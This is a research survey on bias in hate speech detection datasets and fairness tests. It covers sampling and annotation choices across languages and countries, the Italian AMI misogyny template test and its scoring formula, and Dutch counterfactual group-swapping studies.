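| Dutch | Belgian Facebook comments (2016); DALC, 11,292 tweets | 0.75 for abusive language (2021); 0.83 for offensive language (2022) | Causes of errors sorted by hand (2022); group-swapping tests (2025) |

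## Which languages, countries and targets the training data cover

Before training a hate speech detector, its makers choose where to look for posts, which words to search for, what counts as hateful and who labels the posts. Each choice affects which groups and countries the training data cover.

### How bias enters a dataset

Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024), in *NaijaHate*, measured how many hateful tweets a keyword search misses. They listed 89 words associated with hatred in Nigeria and 45 words for groups that often attract it, and labelled 1,607 Nigerian tweets selected with the help of these lists. They also labelled 30,000 Nigerian tweets chosen at random. Of the hateful tweets in the first sample, 7.5% contained none of the keywords, compared with 93.8% in the random sample. The second figure could be off by several points because the random sample contained only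 about 48 hateful tweets, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance. A detector trained on the results of a keyword search learns mostly from hateful tweets that contain words its makers had already listed.

A keyword can also mean different things in different places. For *AfriHate*, Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025) collected tweets in 15 African languages and found that their Hausa keywords returned mostly harmless tweets. One reason was words like *aboki*, which means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south.

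The choice of platform partly determines which countries a dataset covers. *The Unseen Targets of Hate* (Yu, Sen and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 492 datasets of hateful communication published up to March 2022 and found that 55% of them used Twitter, followed by YouTube (11%) and Facebook (10%). A country where few people tweet, such as Denmark, will contribute little to a collection of tweets, even if its Facebook pages contain a lot of hatred.

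Researchers define hate speech using different lists of protected groups. *AfriHate* includes politics, so it counts a Yorùbá tweet that insults everyone in a Nigerian political party as hate speech, though most definitions would treat it as merely offensive. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) compared the groups named in many datasets' definitions and found that some lists are closed, while others allow further groups with wording like "groups such as". Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, doubt that a complete and accurate breakdown of hate speech exists and ask researchers to write down their assumptions instead, which would at least help people who reuse the data. *Explain the Flag* (2026) reused English, French and Greek collections and found that the original labels did not always fit its own definition, so 18 people from organisations working on hate speech and digital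 rights relabelled the texts.

The last step is to merge the annotators' answers, usually by majority vote. With small panels, the result can depend on who is on them. In *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection in Social Media Using Translation-Based Approaches*, three people in their twenties labelled the tweets in each language: one woman and two men for Spanish, two women and one man for Urdu. For example, if 80% of women and 30% of men would call a tweet hateful, a panel of one woman and two men would label it hateful about 43% of the time, and a panel of two women and one man about 74% of the time. The merged label would not show that anyone had disagreed. The annotators for *Explain the Flag* could also answer "unsure", and whether borderline texts tended to end up as hate speech or as harmless depended on how the researchers merged the answers.

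### Eight languages and the countries behind them

*From Languages to Geographies* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) surveys the origins of hate speech datasets in Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish. The researchers searched an online catalogue, an earlier survey and the first three pages of Google results for each language, and found 143 candidates. They kept the 75 that were documented, obtainable and about hate speech rather than something broader such as general toxicity.

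| Language | Datasets | Labelled posts | Share of labelled posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 29 | 623,272 | 41% |
| Arabic | 12 | 478,326 | 32% |
| Turkish | 6 | 151,921 | 10% |
| German | 7 | 120,085 | 8% |
| Spanish | 7 | 48,861 | 3% |
| Portuguese | 5 | 46,914 | 3% |
| French | 6 | 25,486 | 2% |
| Indonesian | 3 | 14,904 | 1% |

English still has more datasets than any other language, though its share fell from 100% in 2016 to 39% in 2023. The number of English datasets kept growing, but the number in other languages grew faster.

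The 39% probably makes the field look more balanced than it is. English accounted for 75 of the 143 candidate datasets, or 52%, before the researchers removed those that were unavailable or off topic. Yu and colleagues, who included cyberbullying and toxicity, put English at 61%, but they read only papers written in English and so will have missed some work in other languages. A single collection of 403,688 Jordanian tweets makes up 84% of the Arabic total.

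To find out which countries the posts came from, Tonneau and colleagues obtained the identification numbers of the original tweets for nine of the 15 English datasets drawn wholly or partly from Twitter, six of the 11 Arabic ones and four of the six Spanish ones. They then asked Twitter for the coordinates that some users attach to a tweet and the location that users write in their profile. If a tweet had coordinates, they used these to identify the author's country. Otherwise they passed the profile text to Google's geocoding service, which turns place names into locations. They checked 50 of the matched profile locations in each language by hand, and between 92% and 96% were right.

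They compared the authors' countries with three populations: everyone who tweeted in the language on one day in September 2022, Facebook and Instagram users, and all speakers of the language.

| Language | Tweets with a known country (share of all labelled posts) | Countries most authors came from | Under-represented countries include |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50,116 (8%) | United States, United Kingdom | India, Nigeria, Pakistan |
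| Arabic | 247,408 (52%) | Jordan | Egypt, Algeria, Iraq |
| Spanish | 13,273 (27%) | Chile, Spain | Colombia, Venezuela, Peru |

Richer countries tended to be over-represented, but for different reasons in different languages. The mix of countries in the English data closely matched the mix on Twitter (a correlation of 0.99), and hardly any of the researchers who built the English datasets mentioned a country. The correlation was only 0.43 for Spanish and 0.21 for Arabic, where some researchers had set out to study one country. Jordan has the largest share of the Arabic data because the researchers who built the largest dataset searched for users in Jordanian cities, and Chile is prominent in the Spanish data because one team searched for Chilean words.

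The Spanish result rests on four datasets, which don't include HatEval, the best known. A single new collection from Colombia could change the ranking, so the finding reflects the choices of a few teams more than a general habit of Spanish-language research. The English result relies on the 8% of posts whose location could be identified, and people who state their location may differ from people who don't. Still, the located posts are mainly American and British, and the locations of the rest would have to follow a very unusual pattern for the collection to represent India and Nigeria.

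The survey also compared where the annotators and the posts came from. For about two thirds of the Spanish and Arabic datasets, the documentation gives both origins and they match at least in part. None of the English datasets gives both. Many name only the crowdsourcing website, which can hide mismatches. In one large collection of English tweets, 48% of the crowdworkers were from Venezuela. They may have done the job well, but they would have been unlikely to recognise local insults from places such as Glasgow or Lagos.

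### Why "Spanish" is not one category

A company checking whether its detector works in Spanish will probably test it on a dataset labelled "Spanish". But Spanish has more than 450 million native speakers in some twenty countries, which differ in their slang, minorities and political disputes.

In 2023, Galo Castillo-López and colleagues used tweets about women and immigrants to test how well detectors trained on one variety of Spanish work on another. What the detectors learned carried over only partly. One of the paper's examples is the verb *fregar*. In Spain it means to scrub or wash up, and telling a woman to do it can be misogynistic. In Ecuador it usually means to annoy someone. A detector trained on Spanish from Spain might therefore flag an Ecuadorean who is complaining about a noisy neighbour, and one trained on Ecuadorean Spanish might miss the misogynistic use.

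Pérez, Miguel and Cotik (2025), in *Exploring Large Language Models for Hate Speech Detection in Rioplatense Spanish*, give more examples from the variety spoken in Argentina and Uruguay. *Trola* means "lie" in Spain but "whore" in Buenos Aires, where the masculine *trolo* is a slur for gay men. *Yegua* means "mare" everywhere and is also an insult to women in Argentina. *Planero*, a contemptuous word for someone who lives on state benefits, is hardly used anywhere else. Whether *planero* is labelled as hate speech also depends on the dataset's definition. A dataset that doesn't count social class as a protected characteristic would treat the word as harmless or merely rude even if its annotators were Argentine.

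Pérez and colleagues knew of only one hate speech dataset in this variety, made from replies to Argentine news outlets on Twitter. They used it to compare BETO, the Spanish-only language model, with three large language models, and marked the comments that contained regional words. They expected that these words might make hate speech harder to detect, but found no conclusive difference. The models did as well on these comments as on the rest, or slightly better. One reason may be that regional words help predict hate speech, since 16% of the comments containing them were hateful, against 9% of the whole dataset.

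This is weaker evidence against a dialect problem than it seems. BETO had been trained on 36,420 Argentine comments, and the prompts for the large language models included twelve Argentine examples and identified the tweets as Rioplatense Spanish. The results therefore don't show how well a detector built for Spain would work in Argentina. The models were also fairly old (the best known was GPT-3.5), and newer ones may recognize far more slang.

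English has the same difficulty. "Paki" is a racial slur in Britain but an ordinary abbreviation in Pakistan, and *From Languages to Geographies* warns that applying a well-represented country's rules elsewhere leads to wrongly flagged posts. Models are also likely to miss hate speech against groups absent from their training data. Nigerians direct a good deal of hatred at the Fulani, an ethnic group that an American dataset would have little reason to include. Dutch, which has far fewer speakers, has the problem on a small scale, as the disagreement between Belgian and Dutch annotators over *zwartzak* showed.

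### Which groups the datasets cover

Yu and colleagues also recorded which groups the creators of the 492 datasets said they were interested in. Race came up in 38% of datasets, gender in 35%, religion in 32%, sexuality in 22% and political affiliation in 19%. Age, body image, disability and social class were rare. For more than a third of the datasets, the creators named no group.

Race is the most common target in English, German, Portuguese and Italian datasets, gender in Spanish and French ones, and religion in Arabic, Turkish and Indonesian ones. These differences may partly reflect what people in those countries argue about, but they also reflect what researchers find interesting or can get funded, and the review can't separate the two. Pooling these datasets to train one multilingual detector gives it more examples of misogyny than of racism in Spanish, and more of racism than of misogyny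 in Italian.

These percentages are based on researchers' descriptions of their data, which do not always match what the data contain. Yu and colleagues examined 15 widely cited English datasets. Seven had definitions that named particular groups, but their creators neither labelled those groups nor made sure that they appeared in the data. Only three were labelled or sampled for exactly the groups named. The reviewers then searched the hateful posts for words associated with each kind of group. In datasets with declared targets, up to 16% of the hateful posts concerned a single category that the creators had not mentioned. The exact figure is unreliable because the word list was crude, with a precision of about 68% in a small check. Still, a detector intended to find hatred of women might partly have learned to find hostility to left-wing politics, if the two often occurred together in its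 training posts.

*AfriHate* is more informative about targets because its annotators recorded the target of every hateful tweet. Across the 15 languages, they marked 7,419 attacks based on politics and 6,958 based on ethnicity, but only 384 based on gender. The Tigrinya tweets included 2,251 political attacks and none based on gender. This is probably because the search words and the political events of the period drew in other kinds of hatred, not because misogyny is absent from Tigrinya Twitter. Muhammad and colleagues acknowledge that some selection bias was unavoidable. A detector trained only on the Tigrinya tweets could achieve an excellent macro F1 with no misogyny in its training data, and the test set would not reveal the problem because it comes from the same tweets.

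### The same post in five countries

Better sampling would not settle how a post should be labelled. For *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) asked people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States to label the same 1,580 English posts. Of these, 980 came from an existing, largely North American collection. The other 600 came from Reddit and YouTube, 150 for each of the four countries outside the United States. The researchers found these posts using hateful words that local people had suggested. Five people per country labelled each post, and the majority decided that country's label.

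The majority labels from all five countries matched on only 56.2% of the posts. Australia and Britain matched most often, on 83.7%, and Singapore and South Africa least often, on 74.0%. In one post, the writer complained about Malays being "holier than thou". Most Australian and British annotators called it hateful, but most Singaporean annotators did not, although Malays are a minority in Singapore. A majority label can also hide disagreement within a country, and Malay Singaporeans might have answered differently from the majority.

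The 56.2% doesn't reflect national differences alone, because people within a country also disagree about hate speech. To estimate how much of the difference was national, Lee and colleagues took the 25 individual answers for each post, drew two panels of five at random regardless of country, and compared the panels' majority labels. They repeated this 100,000 times. The random panels agreed on about 81% of posts, while the average pair of countries agreed on 78.8%. Nationality therefore added only about two percentage points of disagreement on average to the 19% found between random panels. It mattered much more for some pairs, such as Singapore and South Africa, which disagreed on 26% of posts, far more than chance would produce. However, the researchers recruited Singaporeans and South Africans through different websites, so some of that gap may be due to the kind of people each site attracts.

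Two researchers reviewed 400 of the disputed posts and found that the most common likely cause of the disputes was sarcasm, followed by the annotators' own opinions on divisive subjects. Clearer instructions could not easily remove either cause.

*Multi3Hate* (2024) found a similar spread with memes. Annotators in the United States labelled 51% of them hateful, and annotators in China about 63%. Mexican, German and Indian annotators also labelled more memes hateful than the Americans did.

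Because of these differences, a detector's accuracy depends on which country's labels it is tested against. A detector that reproduced the South African labels perfectly would match only 74% of the Singaporean ones, and someone in Singapore might conclude that it was a poor detector. Lee and colleagues found a smaller gap with GPT-4, which matched 80.6% of the American labels and 74.7% of the Singaporean ones. Telling the model that the question was about Singapore did not help. GPT-4 is old now, but a newer model's accuracy would also depend on whose labels were used.

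The five countries still agreed on more than half of these posts, which were chosen to be difficult, so their disagreements don't show that labels are arbitrary. Researchers can keep every annotator's answer and report a detector's score separately for each country's labels, which would show which country's judgements it matches best. A platform has a harder problem, because it must either remove a post or leave it up. If it trains its detector on majority labels from one country, it in effect applies that country's standard to everyone, perhaps without noticing.

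### Datasets that start from a country

Some recent teams have begun with a place instead of a language. In the most thorough example, *NaijaHate*, Tonneau and colleagues collected the tweets of 2.8 million users whose profiles gave a location in Nigeria, following mentions from one Nigerian user to the next until they found no new users. About 77% of the tweets were in English and 7% in Nigerian Pidgin, with smaller shares in Hausa, Yoruba and mixtures. A collection restricted to either standard English or Nigeria's other languages would have missed part of this conversation. *A multilingual dataset for offensive language and hate speech detection* (2024) found that earlier Nigerian data were almost entirely in English and aimed to fill the gap in other languages.

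The four *NaijaHate* annotators were two women and two men from the Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and Fulani ethnic groups, so that no single group would decide what counted as an attack on the others. Three of them labelled each tweet, following detailed written rules. All three agreed on 90% of tweets, though agreement is easier when most tweets are plainly harmless. Strict rules also reduce disagreement, but they leave much of the decision to whoever wrote them rather than to the annotators.

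To avoid relying on keywords, the team trained a first detector on the keyword tweets, ran it on 100 million others, and had people label 100 of those it scored highest. They added the new labels to the training data and repeated this 25 times. Of the hateful tweets found this way, 72.5% contained none of the original keywords, so the method reached further than a keyword search. About a quarter of all the tweets labelled were hateful, so it also needed far less labelling than random sampling to find them. Its weakness is that the detector still determines which tweets people label. Muhammad and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for African languages with little data, and when they reused some Nigerian Pidgin tweets collected this way, they had the hateful and offensive ones labelled again.

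*NaijaHate* tested detectors on the random sample, where they scored far lower than on the selected tweets. Three people labelled each of the 30,000 tweets, so finding about 48 hateful ones took 90,000 judgements, or nearly 1,900 per hateful tweet. As with the Danish test set, there are too few hateful examples to tell whether a detector protects one group better than another, though the sample can show how well it works for Nigeria overall.

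*AfriHate* relied more on local knowledge in its search. Native speakers proposed keywords, and social media influencers asked their followers to submit more through an anonymous form. Large crowdsourcing sites have few workers who speak these languages, so the team trained native speakers as annotators and put another native speaker in charge of quality for each language. In eight of the languages, annotators first picked out tweets that looked hateful or abusive, and others then labelled them. This raised the number of useful examples, and probably also the measured agreement, because doubtful tweets were less likely to be selected. The team published each annotator's labels, so other researchers can study the disagreements instead of relying on the majority label.

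Some work from 2025 and 2026 covers regions within a country or media other than text. *BIDWESH* (2025) covers three regional dialects of Bangla (Noakhali, Chittagong and Barishal), with 3,061 sentences in each. Experts from each region translated the sentences into their dialect and then labelled them. Because the sentences are the same in every dialect, harder content can't explain why a detector does worse in one of them. But a translated sentence may not resemble what an angry person in Chittagong would write, and translators who label their own work already know what they meant.

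Two new Spanish collections consist of videos. *MexHat* (Tlelo-Coyotecatl and Escalante, 2026) labels about 1,000 clips in a Mexican context as hateful, offensive or neither. *Beyond Binary Classification* (2026) covers sexism across the Spanish-speaking world and classifies videos by regional variety, based on accent, vocabulary and cultural references. Latin American Spanish made up the largest part, and Mexican and Central American speech were the most common within it. Some videos, such as those with only music or a robotic voice, could not be classified by region. With the other videos, researchers can compare a detector's errors on speakers from Spain and from Mexico, which the older Spanish tweet collections seldom allow.

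## Testing Italian misogyny detectors for bias against words for women

A collection of tweets that attack women contains many ordinary words for women, and a detector can learn to treat those words as signs of abuse. In 2020, Italian researchers tested detectors for this mistake in a shared task called Automatic Misogyny Identification (AMI), part of EVALITA, the campaign that also hosted HaSpeeDe.

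### How a detector learns a harmless word as a sign of abuse

Suppose a training set has equal numbers of misogynous and harmless tweets, and 100 of them contain *moglie* ("wife"). Because the collectors were searching for abuse, 80 of those 100 are misogynous. *Moglie* is therefore four times as common in misogynous tweets as in harmless ones, so a simple word-counting classifier multiplies the odds of misogyny by four when a sentence contains the word. If the other words in "Mia moglie insegna matematica" ("My wife teaches mathematics") are equally common in both classes, the odds rise from 1:1 to 4:1, a score of 0.8. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags the sentence as misogynous.

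A neural network also processes the words around *moglie*, so it could learn that the verb or adjective is what makes a tweet abusive. But it is trained only to match the labels, and treating *moglie* as abusive gives the correct label for 80 of the 100 tweets. If the test tweets come from the same search, this shortcut also raises the test score.

Word counts in the training data don't reliably show which words a detector has learned to associate with misogyny. In *Is My Model Biased?*, Godoy and Tommasel (2021) compared two lists for English tweets from an earlier AMI task: words that occurred mostly in misogynous tweets, and words that a trained classifier labelled misogynous when given them alone. Only "bitch" was in the top five of both. The classifier scored the word stems "femal" and "ladi" above 0.9 on their own, but neither was among the top five words for skewed use. Five words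 per list is a small basis for comparison, and the lists were ordered differently, so the mismatch may look larger than it is. It is still a good reason to test the trained detector itself.

### Template sentences, first in English

Ordinary test tweets are poorly suited to measuring this bias because some words appear in much more abusive contexts than others. In *Unintended Bias in Misogyny Detection*, Nozza, Volpetti and Fersini (2019) instead wrote templates, which are short patterns with a gap for a word, such as "appreciate ___" and "hit ___". They filled the gaps with synonyms for "woman" and their plurals to produce 1,464 English sentences, half of them misogynous, with every word in the same contexts. They left out words that occurred fewer than three times in the training tweets, since mistakes on unfamiliar words could have other causes.

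Their detector was slightly more accurate on real tweets than the winner of the 2018 competition, but its AUC fell from 0.72 on the test tweets to 0.63 on the templates. Its error rates also varied from word to word. This variation is stronger evidence of bias than the drop in AUC, which could have occurred because the template sentences are unlike tweets.

To reduce the variation, Nozza and colleagues added harmless tweets containing the affected words from an outside source, until the share of tweets with each word that were misogynous roughly matched the share in the whole dataset. As a control, they added the same number of random tweets from that source. In the table, lower variation means more equal treatment of the words.

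| Training data | Variation in false positive rates | Variation in false negative rates | AUC on real tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tweets | 17.5 | 20.6 | 0.717 |
| Plus random tweets | 11.4 | 26.3 | 0.713 |
| Plus harmless tweets with the affected words | 9.6 | 18.7 | 0.705 |
| The same, also balanced by tweet length | 8.8 | 12.4 | 0.700 |

The random tweets alone produced about three quarters of the improvement in false positives that the chosen tweets did, so much of the gain came from having more data. The choice of tweets mattered more for false negatives, because random ones made the variation worse. However, the detectors trained on the chosen tweets missed more misogynous sentences, probably because all the added examples were harmless.

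### The Italian test

*AMI @ EVALITA2020* (Fersini, Nozza and Rosso, 2020) describes an Italian task that used the same method. Teams received 5,000 labelled tweets for training and were tested on 1,000 more, half of them misogynous. Tweets labelled "not misogynous" could still be insulting, and one calls a male footballer a bitch. A separate fairness task added 2,014 template sentences for training and 1,908 for testing, again half misogynous. For example, "Apprezziamo donne" ("we appreciate women") is labelled not misogynous, and "picchiamo donne" ("we beat women") is labelled misogynous.

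The test used the singular and plural of nine nouns, including *donna* (woman), *fidanzata* (girlfriend), *mamma* (mum), *nonna* (grandmother) and *casalinga* (housewife). All nine are feminine, so adjectives only have to agree with them in number, which makes swapping words easier than it usually is in Italian. The sentences are still stilted, since an Italian would normally say "apprezziamo le donne", with an article.

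### Three scores for three kinds of error

AMI took its bias measures from earlier work on English. Each measure is an AUC that shows how well a detector ranks misogynous sentences above harmless ones. The measures differ in which sentences they compare. The "subgroup" consists of sentences that contain a particular word, and the "background" consists of all the others.

| Score | Misogynous sentences | Harmless sentences | What a low value means |
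|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | With the word | With the word | The detector can't tell abuse from harmless use of the word |
| BPSN (background positive, subgroup negative) | Without the word | With the word | Harmless sentences with the word score too high, risking false positives |
| BNSP (background negative, subgroup positive) | With the word | Without the word | Misogynous sentences with the word score too low, risking false negatives |

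Here is an invented example with eight sentences, four of which contain *casalinghe* ("housewives"):

| | Misogynous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| With *casalinghe* | 0.95, 0.85 | 0.70, 0.55 |
| Without *casalinghe* | 0.80, 0.60 | 0.30, 0.10 |

The BPSN score is the share of pairs in which a misogynous sentence without *casalinghe* (0.80 and 0.60) scores higher than a harmless sentence with it (0.70 and 0.55). This is true of three of the four pairs, all except 0.60 against 0.70, so the score is 0.75. The subgroup and BNSP scores are both 1, because every misogynous sentence with *casalinghe* scores higher than every harmless sentence, with or without the word.

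The detector ranks sentences about housewives correctly among themselves but scores them all too high. Any threshold low enough to catch the misogynous sentence at 0.60 also flags the harmless one at 0.70. The AUC for all eight sentences together is 0.94, which barely reflects the problem.

### What the ranking measured

The fairness ranking combined the AUC on real tweets, $A$, with the three bias scores for each of $N$ words. In shorter notation, this is the formula that Fersini and colleagues print, and EVALITA's *Evaluation Metrics*, a page on the task's website, gives the same one:

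$$\text{Score} = \frac{A}{2} + \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{w}\left(\text{Sub}_w + \text{BPSN}_w + \text{BNSP}_w\right)$$

Here $\text{Sub}_w$ is the subgroup AUC for the word $w$, and the other two terms are its BPSN and BNSP scores. The formula as printed is wrong. Each AUC can be as high as 1, so a word's three bias scores can add up to 3 and the whole score can reach 2. A detector that guessed at random would get 1.0, but the best system in the competition scored only 0.88. The reported scores make sense if the organisers divided by $3N$, which makes the second half an average of the three bias scores.

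The second-placed team, PoliTeam, published its error counts, which support this reading. The *Automatic Misogyny Identification Task Guidelines*, by Fersini, Nozza and Rosso (2020), required teams to submit a label of 0 or 1 for each text instead of a score. For such labels, AUC is the average of the true positive and true negative rates if ties count as half. PoliTeam missed 72 of the 500 misogynous test tweets and wrongly flagged 157 of the 500 others, which gives an AUC of 0.77. Its total was 0.818, so its bias scores must have averaged about 0.87 if the organisers divided by $3N$. Under the printed formula they would have averaged 0.29, far worse than guessing.

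The use of labels has a more serious consequence. The 1,908 test sentences divide evenly among the 18 word forms, with 53 misogynous and 53 harmless sentences each. If the organisers did distribute them that way, the bias half of the ranking reduces to

$$\frac{1}{3N}\sum_{w}\left(\text{Sub}_w + \text{BPSN}_w + \text{BNSP}_w\right) = \frac{\overline{\text{TPR}}+\overline{\text{TNR}}}{2}$$

where the bars stand for averages over all the words. Each word's error rates count once in its own scores and again as part of the background for the other words, and after averaging every word has the same weight. The right-hand side is just the share of template sentences that the detector gets right.

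The ranking therefore did not depend on whether the errors were concentrated in a few words or spread over all of them. A detector that misclassified all 106 sentences with *nonna* and no others would score 0.94 on the bias half, as would one that made 106 errors spread evenly over the 18 words, about six for each. Under Dixon and colleagues' definition of unintended bias, only the first detector is biased.

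Submitting scores instead of labels would have made such differences detectable but hidden another kind of bias. Every template sentence contains a word for women, so the background for *nonna* consists of sentences about mothers, girlfriends and housewives. If a detector scored all the template sentences too high by the same amount, their order and all three bias scores would stay the same. Adding template sentences without any word for women would have solved this.

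A plain average can also hide a weak result for one word. In their English study, Nozza and colleagues also used a power mean, which gives the lowest scores more weight. Their remedy made almost no difference by that measure, with the original detector scoring 0.594 and the two treated ones 0.593 and 0.595.

### The results and the winner's remedy

Eight teams entered the accuracy task, but only four entered the fairness task. The organisers' baseline, a support vector machine that counted words, scored 0.602 for fairness, and the lowest entries were about level with it. The main runs for which the teams described their training data were:

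| Run | Added to the training tweets | Fairness score |
|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw, run 2 | Template sentences and Wikipedia sentences | 0.882 |
| PoliTeam, run 3 | Template sentences; also used word lists | 0.818 |
| PoliTeam, run 1 | Template sentences | 0.814 |
| fabsam, run 1 | Template sentences | 0.705 |
| Jigsaw, run 1 | Nothing | 0.649 |

According to the organisers, only Jigsaw, the Google team behind the early English work on "gay", explicitly tried to reduce unintended bias. In *Jigsaw @ AMI and HaSpeeDe2*, Lees, Sorensen and Kivlichan (2020) describe taking about 11,000 sentences from Italian Wikipedia that contained the words in the fairness test, labelling them all harmless and adding them to the training data. Dixon and colleagues had used the same method in English.

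Jigsaw's two runs show that an accuracy ranking is a poor guide to this kind of bias. They took the top two places in the accuracy task, with scores of 0.738 and 0.741, but their scores in the fairness task were 0.23 apart.

Jigsaw's better run trained on both the Wikipedia sentences and the 2,014 template sentences, while its other run used neither, so the gap between them can't be credited to the Wikipedia sentences alone. Separating the two effects would require a run with the templates but without Wikipedia. PoliTeam's results suggest that the templates account for much of the gap. Attanasio and Pastor (2020), in *PoliTeam @ AMI*, explain that they trained on the template sentences so that their system would learn their structure. The system reached 0.814 with no special treatment for bias. Adding lists of misogynous words raised the score by only 0.004, although the organisers attributed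 PoliTeam's success partly to those lists.

Training on templates worked less well for Fabrizi (2020), who also combined tweets and templates in *fabsam @ AMI* and scored 0.705. He found that his network had overfitted to the identity terms in the training data, and that it misclassified many template sentences while doing very well on real tweets. Jigsaw and PoliTeam started from large pre-trained language models, while Fabrizi built a smaller network on top of ready-made word vectors, which may explain part of the difference.

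The organisers supplied the list of tested words with the test data, so the Jigsaw team knew exactly which words to look for in Wikipedia. A platform would not have that list. Even with it, the added sentences covered the words unevenly. *Donna* and *donne* accounted for about two thirds of the sentences, while *morosa*, another word for girlfriend, appeared in six and its plural in none.

### What template sentences cannot show

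Across the submitted runs, about 39% of predictions for *nonna* ("grandmother") were wrong. For example, systems often misclassified "nonne belle" ("beautiful grandmothers"). Fersini and colleagues attribute the errors to *nonna* being an unusual target, so the errors don't necessarily show that the detectors had learned the word as a sign of misogyny. Detectors may behave unpredictably on words that were rare in their training data, which is why Nozza and colleagues had removed rare words from their English test. The systems also misclassified about 48% of sentences with the rare verbs *malmenare* ("beat up") and *seviziare* ("torture"), but those errors are little evidence of how detectors treat different words for women.

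Template sentences also test only the words that someone thought to include. When Attanasio and Pastor examined PoliTeam's mistakes on real tweets, they found that 15% of its false positives, about 24 tweets, contained *gola* ("throat"). The word can have a sexual meaning and the system had learned to associate it with misogyny, but no list of words for women would include it. Other false positives came from people who quoted misogynous remarks to criticise them, or who made fun of themselves. Short templates with one verb or adjective contain no quotation or irony, so they can't reveal these errors. They also can't test for reclaimed slurs, whose meaning depends on who is speaking.

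Lees and colleagues themselves warned against judging a detector only on artificial sentences. Most of their individual models did well on nearly all the words, but performance dropped clearly for *donna*, which the team suggested might reflect a limit of the test. They couldn't check the result on real tweets because the tested words appeared too rarely to analyze separately.

The real tweets that make up the other half of the ranking have problems too. In *MDD @ AMI*, El Abassi and Nisioi (2020) point to several test tweets labelled misogynous for no obvious reason. One reads "troppo acida... non mangio yogurt" ("too sour... I don't eat yogurt"). It may have been a reply to a picture of a woman, since *acida* can also describe a person, but a detector given only the text lacks that context. Lees and colleagues also suspected labelling mistakes, in their case among tweets that their models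 had flagged but the annotators hadn't.

Finally, AMI compares words for women only with each other. A detector could treat *donna* and *nonna* alike and still flag harmless sentences about women more often than the same sentences about men or Muslims. Testing for that requires swapping the group named in a sentence, as a later Dutch study did.

### Later remedies tested on Italian

Adding harmless sentences works only for words that developers already suspect. In *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022) proposed a method that needs no list of such words and instead changes how a BERT model learns to use context. BERT represents each word as a weighted mix of information from the words in the sentence, with attention weights that add up to 1. If the model has learned to treat one word as a sign of abuse, it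 may build that word's representation from very few others and largely ignore the rest of the sentence.

Entropy measures how widely the attention is spread. If $a_{ij}$ is the weight that word $i$ gives to word $j$, then

$$H_i = -\sum_j a_{ij}\log a_{ij}$$

In a sentence of four words, equal weights of 0.25 give an entropy of 1.39 (using natural logarithms). If one weight is 0.97 and the others are 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.17. During training, the method penalizes words with low entropy, so the model has to balance matching the labels against using more of the context. For *moglie*, this should push the model to give more weight to whether the next word is "insegna" or an insult.

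On three collections in English and Italian, the resulting model equalled or beat the best earlier methods on both hate speech classification and measures of bias. The method also reveals which words the model has overfitted to, so it could in principle find a word like *gola* that no one had listed. Someone still has to judge whether relying on each word is unfair, because some words, such as slurs, may deserve a high score in most contexts.

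Fersini, Rosato and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning Representations in Automatic Misogyny Identification*, instead looked for better settings for the detector. Developers normally choose settings, such as how fast a model learns, by trying several combinations and keeping the most accurate. Multi-objective optimisation lets them pursue two goals at once, for example accuracy and low bias. The Bayesian version uses the results so far to predict which combination is worth trying next, which reduces the number of training runs. If one detector has an AUC of 0.90 and a bias score of 0.80, and another has 0.88 and 0.87, the developers have to decide whether gaining seven points on the bias score justifies losing two points of AUC. Fersini, Rosato and colleagues tested their approach on Italian data and reported that it helped to reduce biased predictions. Tuning can only improve what the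 chosen bias measure captures. If the measure were the AMI score calculated from labels, the search would not favour a detector that treats all the words equally.

Spanish had a misogyny detection task in 2018, two years before the Italian fairness test. *AMI*, a page from Spain's distance-learning university, UNED, lists the competition's subtasks for Spanish and English: finding misogynous tweets, then classifying the type of misogyny and its target. None of them concerned fairness. No shared task in 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the Italian fairness ranking or created a Spanish one. A version of the AMI template sentences is still available on AlphaNeural, which presents them as an ordinary two-class classification task.

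A Spanish version would take little work to produce, but its developers would have to choose the words country by country. The word for "girlfriend", for example, is *novia* in Spain and often *polola* in Chile.

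## Swapping one group for another: the Dutch fairness study

AMI compared words for women only with each other. Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, compared 85 words for nationalities, religions, sexualities and other kinds of group. They open with two sentences, "All Moroccans are troublemakers" and "All Dutch are troublemakers". These are counterfactuals of each other, meaning that only the group differs, so they call a detector unfair if it gives the first a score of 0.98 and the second 0.10.

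The researchers retrained a Dutch detector on counterfactuals, posts in which they had swapped one group for another, and then tested on other swapped sentences whether it treated groups more equally. On average it did, but all of the improvement came from harmless sentences. On toxic sentences the gaps between groups grew. Part of the improvement may only mean that the detector had become less likely to flag anything.

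### A Dutch list of groups

In *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2021) had already swapped groups in English posts, using a list of 77 terms. A translated English list would not have suited the Netherlands, where Moroccans are a prominent minority, unlike in the United States. Bauer and colleagues left out Sikhs, who seldom come up in Dutch hate speech. Their list also has words with no direct English equivalent, such as *allochtoon* (a person with a migration background) and *mocro* (slang for a Moroccan).

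Other teams have faced the same problem. For their Dutch test of language models, Strazda and Spanakis replaced "Mexican" with "Moroccan" where it fitted and dropped 45 of the 1,508 American sentence pairs, including those about the Amish. *Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis* (2023) describes a German test whose makers took their terms from government bodies and non-governmental organisations that name the immigrant groups most often targeted by hatred. Using such sources makes the list depend less on which groups the researchers happen to think of.

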